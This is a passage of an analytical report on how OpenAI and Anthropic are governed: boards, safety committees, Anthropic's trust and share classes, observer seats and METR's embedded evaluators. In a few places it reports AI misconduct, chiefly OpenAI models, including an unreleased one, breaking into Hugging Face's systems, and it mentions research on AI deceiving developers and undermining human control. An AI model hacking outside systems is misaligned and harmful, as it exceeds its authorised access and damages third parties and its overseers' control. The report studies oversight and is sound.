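The new board added members with long experience of large organizations. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. It also announced that Altman was returning as a director. The board created a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy.

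These changes addressed the inexperience Sutskever had complained about, but they didn't replace the safety expertise the board lost when Toner and McCauley left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for highly capable AI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee. Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that Altman led it alongside D'Angelo and Seligman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety, joined the board that August. A month later OpenAI made him chair of the committee and took Altman off it. Its other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Peters reported that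 the committee could now delay a model's launch over safety concerns and that executives would brief it on safety tests before major releases.

#### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed the approval, or at least the acquiescence, of the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025. They used that position to get commitments that no donor had obtained. When Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, announced that she wouldn't object, she listed the main terms:

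- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
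- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and gets the information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.

The second commitment goes well beyond the balancing duty in Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, but its effect depends largely on what counts as a safety question. Most executives would accept that a model's ability to help make weapons is a safety question. They might call the safety team's computing budget a business matter, even if it affects safety more over the years.

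California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can also enforce these terms without a board seat. He signed a binding agreement with OpenAI and, less than a year later, opened an investigation of the company after its AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). An attorney general can demand documents and sue, and OpenAI's staff can't remove that power by threatening to resign. But attorneys general have many other duties, and their successors may not care about AI.

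#### Nearly the same people on both boards

The Foundation formally oversees the company, but in October 2025 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Taylor chaired both. If the company's directors went along with a reckless plan, a majority of the Foundation's directors would have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board. The two boards can still reach different decisions because they have different duties, but they provide much less protection than two boards with no members in common would.

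Altman is also a Foundation director. He has only one vote and no longer sits on the safety committee, but he has a say in choosing new Foundation directors because the existing directors select them. No outside funder has a right to name a director.

### Who is there for safety

Two members of the Foundation's board, Kolter and Paul Christiano, clearly have a background in AI safety. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He was appointed in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for the Foundation to have a second director with no seat on the company's board. Neither he nor Kolter works for OpenAI's management or has a vote on the company's board.

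In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither the industry in general nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

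Christiano also tried to keep outsiders from treating his appointment as an endorsement, the worry Hoffman had raised about Karnofsky's seat in 2017. He wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by behavior and results they can verify. Many people will draw conclusions from his appointment anyway, but a written disclaimer on the first day takes little effort, and other directors in his position should issue one too.

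He remains a senior technical advisor at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. This creates a conflict of interest with his role at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself at the center from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. He therefore keeps his full role at OpenAI, while the government loses his help with the work he is best known for.

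If the safety committee's other members haven't changed, its five members are now Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Assuming it decides by majority, the two safety researchers, Kolter and Christiano, need one more vote. D'Angelo might provide it, since he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he then worked with him for years. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman also sit on the company's board, so they hear the commercial case for each release as well as the safety case.

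Safety-minded directors now have a more useful power than they did in 2023, but less chance of controlling the company. Toner and McCauley could help dismiss a chief executive but had no separate say over a model's release. Kolter and Christiano can press for a delay without trying to remove Altman. But if they came to distrust him as the 2023 directors did, they would have to persuade most of the Foundation's other directors before they could dismiss him.

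### Whether the committee has stopped a release

In late 2025 Kolter declined to tell reporters whether the committee had ever used its authority. According to UNB, he said it could request delays "until certain conditions are met". In May 2026 he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also said that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety.

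Kolter's reported testimony is the best public evidence that directors at a frontier AI company have changed when a model came out. In it, he didn't identify the models or say how long they were delayed, what the committee was worried about, or whether executives had already decided to wait. Requesting a delay may be enough if executives know the committee can order a halt, but the request could also be a formality. There is no public record of the committee blocking a model outright.

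#### The Astra delay

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its risk rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements and began a limited release about a month later.

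Nothing public shows that the safety committee ordered the pause. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that contains its risk rules, required it. According to Alex Goryachev, under that policy a group of safety staff assesses the risk, executives decide, and the committee oversees the executives. Drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, Сизов (2026) instead wrote in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that the committee has the final say over releases such as Astra. Both accounts can be true if executives decide first and the committee can overrule them.

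OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that summer. The Hugging Face break-in had just become public, and the federal government was working out how to review new models before release. Even an executive with no interest in safety might have chosen to wait a month. The committee may have influenced the decision by making clear beforehand what it would accept, which would not be publicly visible.

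#### Models that never reach the public

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the committee's best-known power, its veto over releases. According to Fortune (2026), a model that OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named played a key role in the attack, and OpenAI has since deactivated the model. A release veto can't prevent harm from a model that the company is still testing or using internally. The committee can also review how OpenAI develops models, so it could demand stricter rules for internal testing, but it would need to know what the company is running and act before an accident.

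After the attack, OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and the committee, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. When Christiano joined that September, Kolter still hadn't commented publicly on the recent incidents. He may have good legal reasons to stay silent during several investigations, but his silence leaves the public with only the company's account of what its overseers think.

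#### What reaches the committee

The committee depends on OpenAI's safety staff for test results and on informal conversations for much of its other information. By Kolter's count, about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI in May 2026. The company had disbanded two well-known safety teams in 2024, though Kolter said other teams had taken over some of their research. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded a third, the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

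In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni said he had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to people, in discussion with board members and senior executives. The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company.

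OpenAI defended the firings by citing a "breach of trust," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms as they understood them. Outsiders can't tell which side is right without the underlying messages. If OpenAI is right, it had ordinary grounds to fire them. Either way, employees who saw colleagues fired after working closely with outsiders and directors may hesitate to call Christiano about a test that worries them.

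Staff opinion at OpenAI is more mixed than the 2023 letter might suggest. Wang coined the term "pacing" for an idea that 394 employees later supported in a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Signing the petition is a much weaker commitment than threatening to quit, and none of the signers has promised to leave if the committee is overruled. But the directors of 2023 had no comparable list of employees who might take their side, and Kolter and Christiano could start by finding out what the signers would want them to ask.

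## Anthropic's record: investor seats, a trust and a stock market listing

Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI while Karnofsky sat on its board, and their first backers shared many of his worries about AI. Anthropic relied only briefly on an investor's nominee to represent those worries. In 2023 it created a trust to choose directors, and when it listed in November 2026 it added a share that gives the founders a majority in most shareholder votes.

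### Safety-minded investors and who got a vote

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded AI safety research for about a decade, led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021. The round raised $124 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy's funder, Dustin Moskovitz.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was a full voting director in Anthropic's early years. His position resembled Karnofsky's at OpenAI, except that it didn't come with a published grant. Open Philanthropy also had unusually close ties to the executives he was overseeing. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Moskovitz owned shares in the company. The marriage had given Karnofsky a reason to leave OpenAI's board, but it didn't prevent his colleague from joining Anthropic's. A critic could fairly ask how freely Muehlhauser could have voted against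 the Amodeis.

Muehlhauser left in May 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. That month the trust appointed its first director, Jay Kreps, who ran the data software company Confluent. None of the outside directors who joined from then until October 2026 came from a safety funder or from AI safety research. A safety funder's employee therefore had a vote on Anthropic's board for about three years at most, and he left before the company's largest models and its listing.

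The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested far more than Tallinn's group, contributing about $500 million of a $580 million round in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, talked about AI risk and funded work on it, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that he saw red flags and gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and no board seat. FTX collapsed that November. In 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to buyers that included an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi.

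Giving FTX only non-voting shares turned out to be prudent. If the shares had carried a right to elect a director, people working for FTX's creditors would have controlled a board seat at a frontier AI company and then sold it to the highest bidder. A safety funder negotiating a transferable seat should consider who would get it if the funder failed.

Anthropic did give its later investors a board seat. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital held it as the director elected by preferred shareholders. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either this director or 61% of the board to approve decisions on a list that Anthropic kept secret. The trust's directors couldn't have approved those decisions alone, even with every seat the trust was due, because three of five directors is 60% and four of seven is 57%. The charter no longer included this rule by the fall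 of 2026, though loops thinks a separate investors' agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic created the trust's special shares, Class T, when it closed its third financing round in 2023. It wanted directors to have the right incentives when its decisions would "reach far beyond Anthropic". Because the trustees have no financial stake, they can choose directors without considering the effect on the share price.

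#### Choosing trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a search of about a year. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Under the company's final prospectus, they do so by majority vote after giving advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit.

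This arrangement keeps shareholders out of the choice of trustees, but it depends heavily on a few people. From August to October 2026 the trust had only three members. Two of them could have chosen the new trustees and, through them, most of the directors of a company that investors had valued at $965 billion in May. Because terms last one year, a trustee who displeases the others can also lose the seat within months.

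#### Choosing directors

The trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. Anthropic tied increases in that number to the passage of time and the amount of money it had raised, and promised the trust a majority within four years in any case. By February 2026 the trust was entitled to elect four of the seven directors.

The trust was slow to use these rights. Anthropic's fundraising appears to have entitled it to appoint a majority of the board by late 2024, when Kreps was still its only appointee. It added Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft who had worked in the first Trump White House, joined in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became the trust's fourth appointee in April 2026.

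Kreps resigned in May, which loops attributes to a presumed conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The trust's appointees had therefore held a majority of the seats for about a month, three years after Anthropic announced the plan.

Some delay in filling the seat is understandable, because people who know AI well often work for a rival, invest in one or sell to one, and the trustees have other jobs. But Anthropic was one of the most valuable private companies in the world and could have attracted almost any candidate without a conflict of interest. The empty seat also left the trust without its majority, and the chief executive could usually break a tie.

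#### Advance notice

Under the charter, Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions that could change the company. loops gives two examples, transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz (2026) published in German, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The notice rule alone doesn't let the trustees block anything, so they have to work through the directors they elect.

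Suppose managers plan to hand a powerful model to another company. They notify the trust, and the trustees ask their four directors to vote against the plan. If one refuses, the trustees can remove that director and elect someone else, normally within a day or two. The new director would still have to exercise independent judgment, but the trustees could look for someone who had already expressed doubts about such deals.

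This could be a powerful check if the notice comes early enough and the decision is on the list. Transferring a model to another company, releasing it to customers and using it internally are different decisions. A trustee worried about a release or internal use would have to rely on directors to raise the alarm.

#### The shareholders' override

Anthropic called the trust an experiment, and the 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher.

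Critics on safety researchers' forums objected to this clause. They argued that if shareholders can abolish the trust, it can only do what shareholders will tolerate, and that outsiders couldn't judge the risk without knowing the exact thresholds and whose shares count. Anthropic's largest corporate investors held stock without ordinary voting rights, so if only voting shares counted, a fairly small group of founders, staff and venture firms might have been able to abolish the trust.

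The clause could also have made a safety funder's shares more useful than a board seat. If the threshold were 80%, for example, a single holder with slightly more than 20% of the votes could protect the trust. A group of early backers with the same combined share could do so too, without sitting on the board.

In October 2026, loops went through the charter and found only one mechanism for converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares, which required the agreement of the trust itself and supermajorities of several share classes. loops inferred that any way to override the trust must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. The charter also mentioned a "Voting Agreement", also unpublished, that the trust seemed to have signed. loops thought it might restrict how the trust chooses directors. Either document could leave the trust with much less power than its shares appear to give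 it, and Anthropic could have settled the question years earlier by publishing both.

### From the safety world to public life

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research group | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher | 2023 | April 2024, for a US government job |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | By August 2026 |
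| Zach Robinson | Head of a charity in the effective altruism movement | 2023 | By August 2026 |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still a trustee, now chair |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2025 | Still a trustee |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of the California Supreme Court | January 2026 | August 2026, for a job at Anthropic |
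| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Summer 2026 | Still a trustee |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still a trustee |

Christiano has been the only trustee whose main work was alignment. But most of the first trustees came from or near effective altruism, a movement that supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. Their successors mostly have careers in government, national security or science. Two of the first five trustees left within a year of being appointed, Matheny to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work and Christiano to join the government. The outside ties that lead safety directors to recuse themselves also make it hard to keep safety experts on a supervisory trust.

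Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That description seems right, but it isn't obviously a flaw. Trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models, and Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 crisis, has more practice at judging people under pressure than most alignment researchers do. The newcomers aren't necessarily relaxed about the danger of AI, either. Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everybody.

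The arrangement is weak when the trustees have to judge whether their directors are asking the right questions. A trustee without technical knowledge can tell that a director is diligent and honest, but may not notice that the director has accepted a poor safety test. The trust could hire its own advisers for this, or fill the empty fifth place with an alignment researcher.

Cuéllar's move is more troubling. He left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests he did anything improper as a trustee. But the trust depends on trustees who want nothing from the company, and they can now see that serving may lead to a senior job there. Anthropic could easily fix this by barring trustees from working for it for a few years after they leave the trust.

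### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new class of stock for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic listed two months later with five classes of common stock, described in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

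| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
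| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |

The trust still elects four of the seven directors. The founders control the general vote, which elects the other three. The later investors lost their separate seat, as usually happens when preferred stock converts at a listing. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but neither can vote for any director.

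#### The founders' share

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* how the Class F share works. The share keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues, so it avoids the dilution that early funders face. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

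Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, so the share gives them about five times as many votes as their stake would. A majority of four can direct how the share is voted. If the group shrank to three and still decided by majority, two people would control most of the general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

KSL reports that when the founders' control ends, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms. An outside investor who won every available election would need several years to replace the directors that ordinary shareholders elect. If the trust still held its stock, that investor could win only three of the seven seats.

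The trust and the founders can each block some of what the other might want. A merger or charter amendment needs approval from the board, where the trust elects most of the members, and then from shareholders, where the founders hold most of the votes. A hostile buyer would have to persuade both. This protection doesn't require either group to be especially concerned about safety, since they only have to disagree with the buyer.

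#### Limits on the trust's choice

The trust's choice for one of its four seats needs additional approval, according to Zinner. Without that seat, the trust's other three directors would need the vote of at least one of the founders' three directors to pass anything at a full meeting of the board.

Daniela Amodei also sits on the nominating and governance committee, which is told in advance about new trustees. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that one holder controls. The trust is meant to make directors independent of management, but its power over the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption, which has allowed a senior manager to help with nominations. Advance notice doesn't let her reject a trustee, but it gives her time to object, and the trustees might prefer to avoid a quarrel with the company's president.

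The employees' Class E stock could matter more. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan for the stock's votes to break ties on some corporate issues. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The filing also provides for the possibility that the trust no longer holds its Class T stock. According to KSL, Anthropic wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions if someone else acquired the stock. There is therefore still some way around the trustees after the listing, though it may not be the 2023 supermajority clause.

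#### A dismissal under the new rules

Suppose the trust's four directors decide to dismiss Dario Amodei in 2027. They have enough votes, and the founders can't use their 50.1% to remove those directors. But the founders could threaten to leave with much of the staff, as Altman's supporters did at OpenAI. If Mowshowitz is right, they could also try to win the employees' support and overrule the trust.

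Giving employees a formal say might make a crisis less destructive. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023, so they could protest strongly only by threatening to wreck the company. Employees with a formal say can object and then return to work. The directors would also have to prepare their evidence for a large, well-informed audience before acting, which OpenAI's board failed to do.

The drawback is that a safety decision would need the support of employees whose savings depend on the share price. At a listed company, they would see the effect of a dismissal on their wealth within minutes. A listing could also reduce this pressure by letting employees sell shares on any trading day, since those who have already sold a lot have less to lose if the company slows down. Anthropic's staff may also care more about AI risk than most, since many joined for that reason. Their votes might protect a cautious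 board in some disputes and defeat it in others.

### What the board has done so far

#### The pause commitment

The clearest test came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Since September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's internal rules for models with dangerous abilities, had committed it to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell short of the policy's requirements. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that stopping alone would do little good if less careful competitors carried on.

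The policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the directors could have refused. By the end of that month, the trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats. No safety funder appears to have had a contractual right to veto weakening the policy, though such a right would have been useful here.

Approving the change doesn't prove that the directors neglected safety. A director might sincerely believe that a pause would hand the lead to a worse company and take Anthropic's safety researchers away from the most advanced models. If that belief were right, keeping the old promise could have done harm.

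But the same argument applies to almost any expensive precaution, and it becomes more tempting as the money at stake grows. Companies make such promises in advance because they expect to find good reasons to break them later. The trust and the board were supposed to make Anthropic's promises more durable than an ordinary company's, and in this case they didn't. A commitment in the charter would have been harder to remove, because amending the charter would have required a shareholder vote as well as the directors' approval.

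The company's filing for its listing, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, takes the same position. Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, although it accepts outside evaluators working inside the company. It also told investors that its plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. The trust's directors could still legally slow that work, but they would be abandoning the strategy that investors had just bought shares to support.

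#### The founders' votes

The founders' request for 50.1% was another test for the directors, because the board had to approve the charter amendment first. The two Amodeis had a personal interest in the amendment, so Dario Amodei shouldn't have been able to use his tie-breaking vote. The trust's three appointees were half of the six directors at the time, and together they could have blocked it.

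The trustees may have had good reasons to allow it. With a majority of the general vote, the founders can defeat any board candidates put up by an activist hedge fund. A trustee worried about pressure from Wall Street could reasonably prefer control by seven people who started the company because of safety concerns to control by thousands of investors who bought shares for profit.

In return, the trust gave up possible allies on the board. Without the founders' share, public shareholders would have elected three directors, who might sometimes have joined the trust's four against management. A large pension fund could plausibly want a chief executive to answer hard questions, and the founders' own nominees probably won't press as hard.

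#### Releases and the safety committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed both, and neither works for the company. Narasimhan's experience in the drug industry may be relevant, because drug companies spend years testing products that could kill people and sometimes abandon them at great expense. However, neither member has a background in AI research, unlike Kolter and Christiano on OpenAI's committee.

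OpenAI's committee also has clearer authority to halt a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly requires managers to defer to the board on such questions. The board could still step in, but without a rule that dangerous models must go to the directors before release, an executive will usually decide whether a particular model needs their attention.

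There is no public case of Anthropic's directors overruling its executives on a release. As with the Israeli boards, this could mean that the directors are passive or that executives avoid proposing what the directors would reject. Anthropic could help outsiders tell these explanations apart by disclosing how often directors have asked for a delay, as Kolter did for OpenAI's committee.

#### Pressure that votes can't remove

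Taking votes away from investors leaves other commercial pressures in place. Zinner reports that at the end of September 2026, Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due over the next twelve months, mostly for computing power. At that rate, about $35 billion would come due if the board held back an important model for half a year.

The company can afford delays for now. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and an accompanying private share sale, enough to cover commitments at that rate for about 20 months even with no revenue. The board may therefore have the most freedom to delay a model in the first year or two after the listing. Over a longer period, the company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, which it can pay for only by selling increasingly powerful systems or raising more money.

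Several of Anthropic's creditors are also shareholders. Chipmakers and cloud companies bought $26 billion of stock without ordinary voting rights in the private sale. Their supply contracts set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used these rights to influence the company, and a diverse group of suppliers is healthier than OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft was in 2023. Even so, a director planning to stop a major release would need to know what the contracts allow each supplier to do.

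### The dispute over the design

Anthropic's defenders can point out that no safety funder has negotiated anything as strong as Class T. The right doesn't expire, doesn't shrink when the company issues shares and survived a listing that ended the later investors' seat. The trustees can replace a director who leaves, which Open Philanthropy apparently couldn't do at OpenAI. The structure also gives people with no financial stake a say in choosing directors, where money usually has the most influence. As for the founders' share, Anthropic's filing describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

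Frazier called the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, who chose the next ones. This could preserve the founders' concern for safety long after they have left, but it could equally produce agreeable trustees whom management would have picked itself. Outsiders would struggle to tell which had happened until the first serious disagreement.

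Some lawyers fear the opposite, that mission guardians are too powerful. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the ice cream company's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states responded by selling their holdings in Unilever. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that the guardians could do whatever they liked, regardless of the damage to Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". On this view, trustees with no money at stake might ruin a company over a cause its owners don't share.

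Later events at Ben & Jerry's make that fear less convincing. Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee in 2022, over the independent board's objections, and ice cream sales continued. The board members kept their seats but couldn't stop the sale, because Unilever owned the assets. Anthropic's trust is better placed in one respect, since its directors run the whole company and would have to approve a sale of major assets. But they would still need the founders and staff to carry out their decisions.

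The evidence so far favors the critics who think the trust is too weak. The trust left seats empty for long periods, and its appointees let the founders take control of the general vote and accepted the end of the unilateral pause commitments. Each choice is defensible on its own, but all of them suited management. A defender could answer that the trust exists for rare emergencies and that Anthropic hasn't yet had one, which may be true. The trustees could easily make that defense more believable by publishing every agreement that binds them and keeping all four of their board seats filled.

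## Access without a vote: observers, embedded evaluators and DeepMind's failed plan

A company can give outsiders access without giving them a vote. OpenAI let Microsoft attend its board meetings for several months, and by late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside researchers work in their offices. The powers and limits of these roles help show how much of a director's influence comes from the vote.

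### Board observers

A board observer attends meetings under a contract, often signed by an investor when it buys shares. The observer usually gets the directors' papers and may speak, but doesn't count toward a quorum. Delaware's corporate statute gives observers no rights, so they have only the rights in their contract.

These contracts commonly let the company withhold papers, or ask the observer to leave, when the board discusses legal advice, trade secrets or a matter in which the observer's backer has a conflict. Companies have reason to withhold legal advice because sharing it outside the board can destroy its confidentiality in court. As directors, Kalisman and Weiss could sue for the documents their colleagues kept from them, whereas an observer could sue only for breach of a contract that probably allowed the exclusion.

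An observer normally owes the company no fiduciary duty. In Obasi v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals (2019), investors sued over a misleading stock offering, and a federal appeals court refused to treat two observers as directors because they couldn't vote, shareholders couldn't vote them out, and their loyalty was to the firm that had appointed them.

That freedom could suit a foundation, because its employee could argue for whatever the foundation wanted without risking the kind of claim Zync brought against Porsche's director. She would still have to keep the company's secrets if her contract required it. But she couldn't make the board meet to decide a question by refusing written consent, as a single director can. If the company were listed and she quit in protest, the federal rule on disclosing a departing director's objections wouldn't cover hers.

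#### Microsoft's seat at OpenAI

Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by November 2023 but learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. On November 29, as Altman returned, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer seat. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, reportedly took it.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024. Its lawyers wrote to OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that Microsoft no longer needed the role. Antitrust regulators in Britain, the European Union and the United States were examining the partnership at the time, and many people who follow the industry thought this scrutiny was the real reason. OpenAI then ended observer seats for all partners, including one that Apple had reportedly been about to take, and said it would brief partners and investors in regular meetings instead.

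Giving up the seat probably didn't weaken Microsoft much. It still supplied OpenAI's computing power, and it had helped to reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023 before it had a seat. A safety funder usually has no comparable source of influence, so losing an observer seat could end its access entirely. A funder that wanted observers at two rival labs might also face the same antitrust objection. American antitrust agencies argued in a January 2025 filing in Musk's lawsuit that the ban on competitors sharing directors extends to observers.

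Observer status is more useful to someone who has a vote elsewhere. Christiano is an observer at OpenAI's commercial company and can take what he hears there to the Foundation's board, where he has a vote.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to test AI models mostly just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, concluded that evaluators need to work inside AI companies.

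In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The following month, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. The team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

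METR's first assessment took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. A part-time director who reads a summary before a quarterly meeting could not examine the company this closely.

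METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

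#### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It said in October that it could require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design, and that METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

Anthropic had broader redaction rights over the first report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The work began in August, before the October announcement, which may explain the broader rights. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

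A UK House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, because it could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's worry is fair, since publishing ways to speed up AI progress could be dangerous. But withholding the evidence leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Two careful evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and readers who can't see it can't judge which is right.

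#### Whether METR can restrain Anthropic

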